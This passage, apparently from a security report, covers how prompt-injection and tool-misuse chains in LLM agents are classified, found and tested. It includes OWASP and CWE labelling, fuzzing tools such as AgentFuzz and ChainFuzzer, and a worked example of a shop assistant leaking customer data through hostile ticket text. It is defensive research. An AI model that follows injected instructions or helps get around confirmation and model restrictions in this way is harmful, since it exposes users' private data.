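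Some harms occur without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that, given a routine request, runs a database update without the condition limiting it to certain records, and so corrupts customers' bookings. A graph that starts only from hostile text would leave this out.

### Choosing a drawing

A stage model is usually enough for a report on several incidents or a review of which kinds of attack an organisation can detect. An analyst deciding what to change in a particular application needs an attack graph. Each graph should cover one harm, because different harms can need different fixes.

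Stages and an attack graph can also be combined. MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases, labelled the steps with ATLAS techniques and joined them in one attack graph. Recurring techniques included prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that this revealed "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on.

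A technique that appears often is a sensible place to look first, but blocking it may not cut every path to the attacker's goal. In one of the four cases, a malicious link changed the agent's settings through a forged web request, a long-known weakness in web applications. According to MITRE, the attacker could then turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host machine. The description includes no prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injection would have left this path open.

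## Classifying a chain that fits several categories

After an analyst draws a chain, somebody usually has to file it under a category in a bug tracker, incident report or yearly count. One category rarely describes the whole chain. The online shop could file its support assistant's two routes by how the attacker got in, which would make both prompt injection, or by result, which would make both disclosure of customer data. Like a stage model, either label hides the middle links, where the routes differ.

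### What the categories describe

Analysts mostly take their labels from three places: OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which is MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The LLM list alone mixes several kinds of category:

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | How an attack gets in |
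| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | A result |
| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Where a fault comes from |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | How an attack gets in |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | A coding defect |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | A design condition |
| System prompt leakage (2026: hidden context exposure) | LLM07 | LLM08 | A result |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Defects in the search index a model draws on |
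| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | A result |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | A design condition |

The last column is an interpretation, and some entries could reasonably go elsewhere. OWASP's description of improper output handling lists conditions that make the flaw more damaging, including two that belong to other categories: a model with privileges that its users lack, and an application open to indirect prompt injection. An application with all three problems can correctly be classified under any of the three categories.

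Only LLM01 and LLM02 kept their meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the OWASP list. LLM05 meant improper output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in 2026, so a chart that adds up LLM05 findings across both years mixes two problems. Entry names are safer to use than numbers, but OWASP also changed what some entries cover. According to Invicti, the entry on system prompts now also covers other hidden text in the model's input, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policies.

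#### The agentic list

OWASP published its agentic list in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and memory. The support assistant needs both lists because an attack can go through its displayed output, which requires no tool, or through its tools.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, defines three relevant categories besides tool misuse (ASI02). In Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), an attacker steers an agent towards someone else's objectives. In Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), an agent inherits more authority than it should have, and in Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), an agent generates or runs unsafe code.

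None of the agentic categories exactly matches insecure output handling. Lakera's *Risk Evolution*, a security vendor's comparison of the two lists, pairs it with unexpected code execution. That pairing fits when the model's text reaches a shell, but the display route runs no code because the console only fetches an image. The closest agentic label for that route is ASI01, which describes the first link in the chain.

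Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as their example of ASI01. The slides illustrate the same category with a variant in which Copilot sends an email thread and its attachments to an outsider. The original attack sent data through an image address, so blocking images would have stopped it but not the variant, a difference that the shared label doesn't show.

#### CWE

CWE entries are narrower and mostly describe mistakes in software, such as cross-site scripting (CWE-79) or command injection (CWE-77). They also suit LLM applications, since Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness in the advisories they studied.

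Converting a CWE number into an OWASP category is less reliable. Singh and colleagues assign cross-site scripting, SQL injection and command injection to prompt injection, while OWASP uses all three as examples of improper output handling. Both views are defensible, since hostile text starts the attack and careless handling completes it, but an analyst's totals would differ depending on which conversion table they used.

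OWASP (2026) says the new edition expands its mappings to CWE, the agentic list and other frameworks. Invicti adds that a single appendix now covers nine frameworks and gives the version of each, which should make translations easier to reproduce. An analyst still has to decide which weakness belongs to which link in the chain.

### How often the labels occur together

Shifat and colleagues measured this on GitHub's public database of security advisories. They searched entries from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and collected 295 advisories affecting 133 software packages. After reading each package's documentation, they excluded packages with no real connection to LLMs, which left 260 advisories. They randomly sampled 100 of these.

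Two annotators independently read each advisory, considered how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and assigned one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled their differences by discussion. In the end, 63 advisories had a single label and 37 had several. The three categories that matter most for chains overlapped heavily:

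| Labels on the advisory | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Prompt injection and output handling | 10 |
| Prompt injection and excessive agency | 10 |
| Output handling and excessive agency | 8 |
| All three | 7 |

The overlaps imply that 11 of the 12 output-handling advisories were also labelled prompt injection or excessive agency (10 + 8 − 7). By contrast, at least 13 of the 17 unbounded-consumption advisories had no other label. Output handling therefore seems to be a category that usually appears with others, at least in this sample.

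Twelve advisories are a small basis for that conclusion. A random sample with 12 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 20%. The keyword search may also have missed advisories that never mention LLMs. GitHub's database covers published packages, so a badly configured assistant inside one company would not appear. That focus on packages may also help explain why supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, since other software might depend on any of them.

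The labels also depend on how the annotators imagined an attack. Shifat and colleagues give the port lookup, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, as an example that fits all three categories, although its advisory only assumes the injection. Some of the other overlaps may rest on similar reasoning, so the figures are better evidence of how flaws could combine than of how attackers have combined them.

### One label each for 6,639 incidents

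The incident analysis behind OWASP's 2026 ranking took the opposite approach, which Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Lambros co-leads the LLM list and Wilson founded it, but they present the paper as exploratory work, not an official OWASP release.

Three language models read each incident description and chose one of 20 categories: the ten existing entries, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that OWASP had merged into existing entries. The models could also answer that an incident fitted none of them.

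The precision of the resulting labels, meaning the share of incidents under a label that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection and for supply chain but 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. It was 31% for hidden context exposure, partly because the models had trouble separating it from prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson point out that many real incidents involve both, because an attacker exposes the hidden text to write a better injection. Such an incident is a short chain, but the models had to give it a single label.

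Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for these errors with a statistical model, ranked the categories by the corrected rates, and compared the result with a ranking by practitioners. Agreement was weak (kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. This kappa can't be compared with the 0.76 from the GitHub study, which measured whether two people gave the same advisory the same labels.

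Two of the largest disagreements were over prompt injection, ranked first by practitioners and twelfth in the incident data, and misinformation, ranked thirteenth by practitioners and second in the incident data. Neither ranking is an obvious standard for judging the other. About 29 people answered the practitioners' survey. A single reviewer produced the answer key of 1,200 incidents. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer initially chose labels that differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. Lambros and Wilson call the reliance on a single reviewer the study's central limitation.

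Lambros and Wilson also contradict themselves about incidents outside the 20 categories. They write in one passage that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents there, and in another that the classifier never used that option and gave every incident a category. The ranking is based on 4,245 incidents if the first account is right, and on all 6,639 if the second is. They report that their checks left the order of the ranking unchanged, but the raw count for any one category is not safe to quote until the contradiction is resolved.

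### Why output handling fell to tenth

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, further than any other entry. All five categories that ranked below it in 2025 now rank above it. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of those other risks. This is a reasonable explanation because the ranking is relative, so an entry can fall without becoming less dangerous.

Lambros and Wilson's analysis supports only part of output handling's fall. They combined the practitioners' ranking and the incident data 16,000 times, varying both within their margins of error. Output handling reached the top five in fewer than one in 20 combinations, so on this method its fall from fifth place looks well supported.

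Lambros and Wilson decline to rank the bottom four categories (misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling) against each other, because neighbouring positions differ by only a fraction of a place. OWASP's published list still numbers them from seventh to tenth. A security team that postponed work on output handling because it ranks below misinformation would be relying on a difference that the analysis could not detect.

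The OWASP ranking is also of little use for assessing a particular application. The support assistant's display route stays open regardless of the category's rank.

### Whether single labels undercount later links

When each incident gets one label, only one link of a chain is counted. This may have lowered output handling's position, but that is an inference, because the incident data does not record second labels.

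Allowing only one label per advisory could have changed the counts in the GitHub sample substantially. If the annotators had always chosen the earliest link in the chain, prompt injection would have replaced output handling wherever the two occurred together, and output handling would have fallen from 12 advisories to at most two. If they had always chosen the coding defect, output handling would have stayed at 12 and prompt injection would have fallen from 18 to at most eight.

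It is harder to tell which part of a chain the language models tended to label. Lambros and Wilson report that the classifier put too many incidents into a few categories, including sensitive information disclosure and misinformation. Both describe results, which suggests that the classifier often labelled the visible harm at the end of a chain. If so, earlier links, including prompt injection and output handling, would be undercounted.

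This could help explain why so few injections were recorded, as could effective defences and unreported attacks. But 6,297 of the 6,639 incidents came from vulnerability databases, whose entries tend to focus on the faulty code. That would favour output handling over prompt injection, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

The statistical correction does not resolve this, because it adjusts for wrong labels but not for missing second labels. A better test would be to take a random sample of the incidents, label every link that the description supports, and compare the totals. Lambros and Wilson have published the text of 6,142 records, so other researchers could do this, but those researchers could not easily check the results against the GitHub study because the published records lack their original advisory numbers.

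### When one label is enough

A single label still has practical advantages. Totals are easy to interpret when each incident counts once, whereas the 100 GitHub advisories have 136 OWASP labels among them. A bug tracker may need to send each report to one team, and a report with three labels could leave three teams waiting for one another to act. Rankings also need a consistent unit, or a long chain would count for more than a short one just because it has more links.

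Annotators who can assign multiple labels may also assign too many. They can add prompt injection to almost any flaw that a model's output could reach, even if nobody has tried that attack. The label then appears on so many records that it no longer helps to distinguish them.

The disadvantages matter most when someone uses the label to choose a fix. If the shop records its tool route only as prompt injection, the report may go to the team that writes the model's instructions, although the more dependable fixes are in the order lookup and the email tool. An organisation can avoid this by labelling each link in the chain and keeping one main label for counting and routing reports.

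### Chains and composites in CWE

CWE already has a way to record how weaknesses combine. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness directly creates the conditions for the next. The earlier weakness is "primary" and the later one "resultant". For example, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs because a number grows too large to store (CWE-190), then reserves too little space and writes past the end of it (CWE-120).

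In a composite, several weaknesses must be present together, and removing any one of them eliminates the vulnerability or sharply reduces the risk. An example is cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request that another site accepts as the visitor's own. MITRE allows analysts to label a real vulnerability CWE-352, so one number can identify the whole combination.

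Composites resemble the AND conditions in an attack graph. Willison's three conditions for data theft are similar, since the theft fails if any one of them is missing. The three conditions would not qualify as a CWE composite, though, because access to private data is often part of an assistant's intended function, not a weakness.

Chains can explain why two competent reviews seem to disagree. MITRE notes that one code scanner may report the primary weakness and another the resultant one, in different parts of the code and under different numbers, and both would be correct. The same can happen with two analysts, so it helps to ask where each of them was looking. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* names four places in the code, which apply to the shop's unsafe order lookup as follows:

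1. At the interaction point, the application takes in outside text, here from the ticket form.
2. At the crossover point, a check fails to guarantee what later code expects. In the shop, the lookup accepts whatever customer name the model supplies.
3. At the trigger point, the lookup sends the finished query to the database.
4. At the activation point, the database runs it.

An analyst who labels the first point will probably write "prompt injection", and one who labels the second will write "SQL injection" or "improper output handling". The four terms work well for a single flow of text into a single sink, but a chain that uses two tools needs a separate set of terms for each tool.

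CWE's published chains are of limited help for LLM applications. In the version of 27 October 2026, the only chain that starts from a weakness specific to generative AI concerns insecure model settings (CWE-1434). The closest match for the tool route is an older chain that leads from an unintended intermediary (CWE-441), essentially the confused deputy, to the exposure of a resource to the wrong people (CWE-668).

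Three common chains have their own CWE numbers, including CWE-692, in which an incomplete list of forbidden inputs leads to cross-site scripting. EchoLeak's last stages began in much the same way, with a filter that recognised only some forms of link, but CWE-692 would be the wrong label because the reply contained an image and no script. Analysts will usually have to write out the sequence of weaknesses themselves.

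A classification should include the CWE names as well as the numbers, because published numbers are sometimes wrong. MITRE's page correctly lists the memory chain as CWE-680, but its introduction gives the number as CWE-690. In the glossary, the same chain appears as CWE-691 in one definition and CWE-680 in another.

#### The NIST Bugs Framework

NIST, the US standards agency, has a stricter notation called the Bugs Framework. It describes each weakness as a cause, an operation and a consequence, and connects two weaknesses only if the consequence of the first is the cause of the second. In the port lookup, the cause is missing code, the operation is validation and the consequence is command injection.

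This notation is close to how analysts already describe a link: a precondition, a mistaken trust and an effect. It is most useful for the parts of a chain that are ordinary code, because the analyst must identify which operation went wrong. It fits the first link poorly, because a model that follows an instruction in a ticket has not failed at an operation that a programmer could find and correct. For a mixed chain, the rule about matching consequences to causes is worth adopting, but the full notation probably adds too little information to justify the extra work.

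### Labelling each link

A labelling scheme for whole chains can be fairly simple:

1. Label each link by what went wrong at that component, without regard to how the attack began or ended.
2. Give the edition with every OWASP number.
3. Add a CWE number only if the link contains a mistake that somebody could repair in software.
4. Record the result separately, so that "disclosure" does not compete with the labels for its causes.
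5. Mark the label as inferred if the evidence for the link is.
6. Choose the main label by a written rule, and keep to it.

For the support assistant, the scheme gives these labels:

| Route | Link | OWASP LLM list | Agentic list | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1. The model accepts an instruction from a ticket | Prompt injection (LLM01:2025, LLM01:2026) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | CWE-1427, prompt injection |
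| Display | 2. The model puts customer data into an external address | Prompt injection (LLM01:2025, LLM01:2026) | ASI01 | None; the model is still following the instruction |
| Display | 3. The console fetches the address | Improper output handling (LLM05:2025, LLM10:2026) | No close match | CWE-116, faulty encoding, if the console should show plain text |
| Tool | 2. The database returns orders unrelated to the ticket | Excessive agency (LLM06:2025, LLM03:2026) | Tool Misuse (ASI02) | CWE-862, missing authorisation |
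| Tool | 3. The email tool sends the orders to an outsider | Excessive agency (LLM06:2025, LLM03:2026) | ASI02 | CWE-862 |
| Both | Result: an outsider has customers' data | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2025, LLM02:2026) | – | – |

Several of these classifications are debatable. If the console is meant to display formatted replies, showing images is a feature, so CWE-116 no longer fits well and the fault is a missing rule about which addresses the console may contact. ASI03 could replace ASI02 on the second link of the tool route if the assistant had picked up credentials intended for someone else, but here it uses its own account, which the shop gave too much access.

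A link can also need two labels. If the attacker also exploited the order lookup's unsafe query, the second link of the tool route would be improper output handling as well, with SQL injection (CWE-89) as the coding defect. If the record had only one of the labels, the shop might fix only the query or only the account's permissions.

A practical rule is to base the main label on the link that the organisation intends to fix first. The display route then goes under improper output handling and the tool route under excessive agency, so each report reaches people who can act on it. An organisation that mainly wants to track how attackers get in could use the first link instead. Its totals would then show far more prompt injection even though the attacks had not changed, so it should publish the rule along with the figures. It is best not to call this label "primary", because CWE uses that word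 for the earliest weakness in a chain.

Yearly reports can give two sets of totals from the same records. Counting the main labels gives the number of chains the organisation found, and counting the link labels gives the number of times each kind of fault contributed to a chain. If the shop had one incident on each of its routes, the main labels would give one case of improper output handling and one of excessive agency. The link labels would count prompt injection in both incidents and would still show that the console and the tools each need attention.

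## Finding chains automatically with program analysis and fuzzing

An analyst can list the sinks and tools of the online shop's support assistant by hand, but a popular open-source agent may have 50 tools and dozens of places where text reaches a database, shell or interpreter. To search such programs for chains, researchers have adapted the established techniques of taint analysis, which follows data through a program, and fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs.

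### Taint analysis

Taint analysis marks data from a source, follows the mark through the program, and reports when marked data reaches a sink. Suppose the shop has an ordinary search page, with no model involved, where staff type a customer's name:

1. The program reads the name from the page, and the analysis marks it as tainted.
2. The program joins the name to a fixed piece of SQL. The result contains tainted data, so the analysis marks it too.
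3. The program sends the result to the database engine, and the analysis reports the path.

If the program passes the name as a parameter instead, the analysis treats the path as safe and reports nothing. Static taint analysis reads the code without running it, so it can cover every path, including some that never occur in practice. Dynamic taint analysis marks real values while the program runs, so it covers only the paths taken in that run.

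### How a model breaks the trail

In the support assistant, a model sits between the customer's text and the query. The program sends a prompt to the model and gets a string back, but no line of code copies the customer's name from the prompt to the string. A static analyser therefore finds only a call to an outside service, and a dynamic tracker loses its marks on the text when the text leaves the computer.

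Comparing a model's input with its output does not always reveal whether hostile text influenced a tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties. The model may paraphrase the hostile text, so no matching words remain. The text may influence which tool the model calls without appearing in the call. An agent may also save the text in its memory and use it days later, in a session that has no record of where it came from.

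An analysis that treats all model output as clean would miss every attack that passes through the model. Treating all of it as tainted would catch more attacks, but would also raise false alarms when no outsider can influence the prompt or when a later check makes the output safe.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false alarms the second rule produces. Its static tool, which has the same name, searched 4,772 open-source projects for paths from a model's reply to a risky function. It found 263 candidates, of which 95 were real flaws and 168 were false alarms. The tool then used a language model to discard candidates that had a fixed prompt or an effective check, which left 78 real flaws and 36 false alarms.

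The paper reports that this filtering lost only four real flaws. Those four and the flaws that remained add up to 82 of the original 95, so the true loss may be as high as 17. The researchers also submitted 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven by the time of publication.

### LLMSmith: searching backwards from code execution

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe LLMSmith, an earlier tool they built to look for remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an outsider run code on a server. They searched frameworks such as LangChain because a flaw in a framework can affect every application built on it.

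LLMSmith starts at a function that executes code. It searches the framework's files for that function's name, works out which function calls it, and repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The resulting call chain shows that this function can lead to the one that executes code, but not that an attacker's text can travel the whole way. The researchers left out data-flow analysis to save time and checked each chain by hand.

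LLMSmith found 51 call chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. PyCG, an existing tool that maps a whole program at once, had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. One of LLMSmith's chains (2.0%) was an incorrect sequence of calls, and seven (13.7%) could not be used to run arbitrary code, in some cases because an attacker could not control the argument and in others because the framework ran the code in an isolated container. The search uncovered 20 vulnerabilities, 17 of which the frameworks' developers confirmed.

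LLMSmith then tested 51 applications that might have inherited the flaws. It sent each one a prepared series of prompts and used the replies to select the next step. A model told to run code may output a made-up but plausible result, so LLMSmith requested answers that are very hard to produce without running code, such as the hash (a calculated fingerprint) of a random string. Attacks succeeded on 17 of the applications.

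### AgentFuzz: steering requests towards a sink

A fuzzer generates inputs, runs a program on them, and changes the most promising ones to make new inputs. Ordinary fuzzers often alter individual bits or characters, which rarely turns one sensible request into another. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed AgentFuzz to change the meaning of a request instead.

AgentFuzz also traces calls backwards from each sink, but it uses the result as a guide for testing. Developers tend to give tools descriptive names, so a language model can read the names in a call chain, infer what the tool does, and write an ordinary request that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz runs the request, records which functions the agent calls, and gives the request a score:

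score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions called match the target in meaning. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance in the code from any function called to the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or call chain, so that it doesn't keep selecting one that makes no progress. D is at most 1 when the distance is at least one step, so the score depends mainly on S, and D mostly separates requests with similar S ratings.

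If the highest-scoring request led the agent to choose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz has a language model rewrite the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the code stopped before reaching the sink, AgentFuzz works out what value the code would accept and puts it into the request. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and monitors the sink to confirm that the value arrives.

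The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with 828 calls to sinks. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, with no false positives. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable, although 14 required extra steps to get past the model's restrictions. The paper's abstract and results table give 23 CVE numbers for these flaws, while one passage gives 27. Testing took 69 hours of computing time, or about two hours per flaw, and language-model use cost at most $6.90 per agent on average.

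#### How many flaws AgentFuzz missed

The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 97% of real flaws (its recall), but this figure is based on only 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. A better indication of what it missed comes from a random check of 83 sinks that it had passed as safe, one of which was vulnerable. At that rate, the roughly 800 sinks it passed would contain about ten missed flaws, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from one to about 50.

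The flaw in the sample was in Devika, an agent that stored text from one request and used it unsafely during a second. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger, so it is poorly suited to finding this kind of chain.

#### Comparing AgentFuzz with other tools

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found ten of the 35 flaws and produced 332 false positives. The researchers conclude that AgentFuzz is 33 times more precise, but this compares AgentFuzz's confirmed findings with a list of call chains that LLMSmith's designers meant to check by hand. The 25 flaws LLMSmith missed are more informative. It missed 16 because its list of sinks was too short, and nine because it couldn't follow indirect calls, where the program chooses which function to call as it runs.

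He et al. obtained a very different ranking on another set of 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz seven. AgentFuzz couldn't analyse 23 of them, mostly in frameworks such as LangChain, and it found seven of the remaining 12. TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith also came almost entirely from types of flaw that LLMSmith doesn't cover. Of the 22 code injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17. An analyst choosing between these tools should therefore check which kinds of program and sinks each one supports before looking at its overall score.

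A larger shared set of known flaws would make such comparisons more reliable. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 flaws and uses them to study automatic repair.

### ChainFuzzer: following data from tool to tool

Attack chains often pass through several tools. An agent might download a file with one tool, save it with a second and run it with a third. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fuzzer to find sequences like this.

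ChainFuzzer first reads the code of each tool and looks for a path from the tool's inputs to a risky function. It ignores functions that receive only fixed values. It then works backwards from each risky tool and connects it to others in two ways:

- **Direct connection.** One tool returns a value that another accepts. A search tool, for example, returns a web address that a download tool can use.
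- **Connection through storage.** One tool writes to a file or database that another tool later reads.

These rules produce many meaningless combinations because so many tools accept and return text. A language model reviews each sequence and discards those an agent is unlikely to use for a realistic task. This saves effort but may remove real attacks, because hostile text can make an agent use its tools in an unusual order.

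For each remaining sequence, a language model writes a request that should lead the agent through it. ChainFuzzer runs the request and compares the tool calls with the intended sequence. If the agent skipped a step or used the wrong file, the model revises that part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once it has worked five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, these revisions raised the share of runs that completed the intended sequence from 27% to 95%.

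Finally, ChainFuzzer puts a test value in the user's request or in content that a tool reads, then checks the sink. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of the value.

ChainFuzzer identified 199 risky tools and 2,388 candidate sequences in 20 open-source agents with 998 tools in total. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The test took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens, finding about three vulnerabilities per million tokens. Wu and colleagues checked 200 sequences by hand and found every connection correct in 183 (91.5%), but they do not give a false-positive rate for the vulnerabilities themselves.

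#### What ChainFuzzer counts as a vulnerability

The 365 findings are not directly comparable with AgentFuzz's 34. The two studies share 13 agents, yet ChainFuzzer's 63 single-tool findings alone are almost twice AgentFuzz's total. Different agent versions and a looser standard of confirmation may each explain part of the gap. For command injection, which accounts for 121 findings, ChainFuzzer requires only that the test value influence a command that reaches the shell. Some agents have a tool for running the user's commands, so reaching the shell may be normal behaviour.

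In 225 of the 365 cases, the test value came from the user's own request. As with any direct injection, this matters only if the user gains access they didn't already have, which depends on how the agent is deployed. The other 140 cases began with outside content and are closer to indirect prompt injection.

All 365 findings end in one of 199 risky tools, so many must also share a sink, and a single repair could close several of them. Wu and colleagues report no CVE numbers or developer confirmations, and they did not compare their own tool with another. Their results are good evidence that sequences of tools create paths that single-tool tests miss, but weak evidence of how many separate flaws the agents contain.

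### A small search on the support assistant

The shop can use the same method on a small scale. The order lookup contains a known sink, because it pastes the customer's name into an SQL query. The analyst needs to find out which tools could supply hostile text as that name. In this example, the ticket reader returns staff notes as well as customers' messages.

The analyst compares what each tool returns with what the lookup accepts:

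| Earlier tool | What it returns | Could it supply the name? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Customers' messages and staff notes | Yes | Keep |
| Order lookup | Orders with delivery notes | Yes, in a second lookup | Keep |
| Parcel tracker | The supplier's text | Yes, although this order of calls would be unusual | Keep, but test last |
| Email | A status from a fixed list | No | Discard |
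| Ticket manager | A fixed confirmation | Not directly | Discard the direct path |

The ticket manager also writes notes, which the ticket reader may return later. This adds an indirect path in which the assistant copies a customer's text into a note, reads the note in another session, and uses part of it in a lookup. Checking only the ticket manager's reply would have missed this path.

To confirm the path from the ticket reader, the analyst sets up a test copy of the assistant with invented customers and no outgoing email. A monitor records each query as it reaches the database. The analyst opens a ticket from a customer called O'Brien-7Q4K and asks the assistant to draft an answer. The unusual ending makes the name easy to find, and the apostrophe shows whether the name can affect the query. There are three possible results:

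1. **The name doesn't reach the database.** The model may have answered without a lookup, so the analyst repeats the test before drawing a conclusion.
2. **The name arrives as a separate parameter.** The path exists, but the query is safe.
3. **The name arrives inside the query, and the database reports a syntax error.** The apostrophe has ended the quoted value early, so a customer's text can change the query.

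The third result confirms the flaw without exposing or changing any real data. It doesn't show how often a model would pass on a hostile value.

This search would not find the assistant's tool route, in which the model emails other customers' orders to a stranger. ChainFuzzer's list of sinks covers commands, code, network requests, templates and SQL, but not email. The analyst could add the email tool as a sink and customer records as a source, but the search would then also report every legitimate reply that mentions an order. To distinguish leaks from legitimate replies, the test has to compare the recipient with the customer who opened the ticket.

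The search would also miss a chain that closes a complaint and then deletes it, because no data passes between those two calls. It could find that chain only if someone added a rule that deletion requires a closed ticket and that the ticket manager can close one.

### Searching records of past runs

An analyst can also look for chains in logs of an agent's past runs. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which takes a log of prompts, model reasoning, tool calls and memory operations, and connects each risky call to the outside content that may have influenced it.

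NeuroTaint first compares the content with the arguments of the risky call, looking for similar meaning as well as matching words. This can reveal a paraphrase of hostile web page text in a report. If it finds no similarity, it removes the content or replaces it with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call. A different decision suggests that the content influenced the agent even though none of its words appear in the call. NeuroTaint also records where stored text came from, so it can connect a call to a document the agent read several days earlier.

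Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of its reports were correct, and it found about 94% of the flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, an existing system that relies on data and tool labels. The analysis added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. They built the scenarios around the same three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, so its results on ordinary logs may be worse.

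A reported flow may be legitimate. For example, the support assistant should let a ticket influence its reply to the customer. Somebody therefore still has to judge whether each flow is acceptable.

### What each method needs and misses

| | Static analysis | Fuzzing | Run-time traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | Source code and lists of sources and sinks | A working test copy, a way to observe the sinks, and a budget for model calls | Detailed logs, including tool arguments and results |
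| **Closed source code** | Cannot analyse it | Can test it from outside, but may not see what happens at the sink | Can analyse any calls that appear in the log |
| **Remote tools** | Sees only their descriptions and the calls to them | Can call them, but may not see their effects | Sees what went in and came out, but not what happened inside |
| **Stored data read later** | Needs a rule that connects writing to reading | Needs a test that covers both steps | Can connect them if the record of origin survives between sessions |
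| **Paths the model rarely takes** | Can find them | May run out of time first | Misses them until they occur |

LLMSmith's framework search, AgentFuzz, TaintP2X and ChainFuzzer all read code to find sinks, so closed source code is their hardest obstacle. Black-box testing avoids this by using only an application's inputs and visible behaviour. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues) uses it to search for indirect prompt injections. Such a test can show that an attack works, but the analyst may still not know which component to repair.

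Having the source code doesn't guarantee complete coverage. He and colleagues note that static analysis has difficulty with programs that load or generate code while running, as LLM applications often do. TaintP2X also supports only Python, so it could not follow the support assistant's display route to its end in a staff console written in JavaScript.

Remote tools need particular care during fuzzing. ChainFuzzer made an average of 11,800 tool calls per agent. Sending that many test requests to the shop's parcel supplier could disrupt the service or create false records. A simulated tracker avoids this, but limits the fuzzer to testing behaviour that the shop has simulated.

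For an application like the support assistant, static analysis is a sensible first step because it takes few resources and covers paths that the model rarely takes. Fuzzing can then confirm some of the candidate paths in a test copy of the application. If it fails to confirm one, the analyst should look for a reason in the code, such as a fixed value or a strict check, before removing the path from the attack graph. If the code shows no such reason, the fuzzer may not have found the right request within its time limit, which was five minutes per sink for AgentFuzz.

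## Testing a chain and rating its severity

A path that an analyst finds in code or logs is only a candidate attack chain. The analyst has to find out whether the whole chain works, how often it works and how much damage it does before the online shop can decide how urgently to act.

### Testing each link and the whole chain

To test a single link, the analyst supplies its precondition by hand and checks for its effect. The tool route needs three such tests, in a copy of the support assistant with invented customers:

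1. Put a harmless instruction in a ticket and check whether the model's raw reply follows it.
2. Call the order lookup directly with the name of a customer who has nothing to do with the ticket.
3. Ask the email tool to write to an outside test address.

The second and third tests run ordinary code, so one call each is usually enough to show what the tools allow. The model's behaviour varies, so the first test needs many runs, as does measuring how often the model goes on to request the lookup and the email.

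All three tests can succeed even though the chain fails. If the email tool rejects long messages, for example, a list of 400 orders may never leave the shop. Only an end-to-end test shows whether each effect supplies the next precondition. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) follows this order in its guide to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Testers start with individual prompts and finish with the entire LLM system.

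An end-to-end test that fails is harder to interpret. *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, Capitella's article for the security company WithSecure, describes applications that pass a request through several model calls in a row. In its example, a workout planner, the first call rewrites the user's request, the second decides where to send it, the third produces a structured plan and the fourth summarises the plan. In one test, the first call did what the attacker wanted, but its output wasn't in the format the next step expected, so the application stopped with an error and the attack appeared to have failed.

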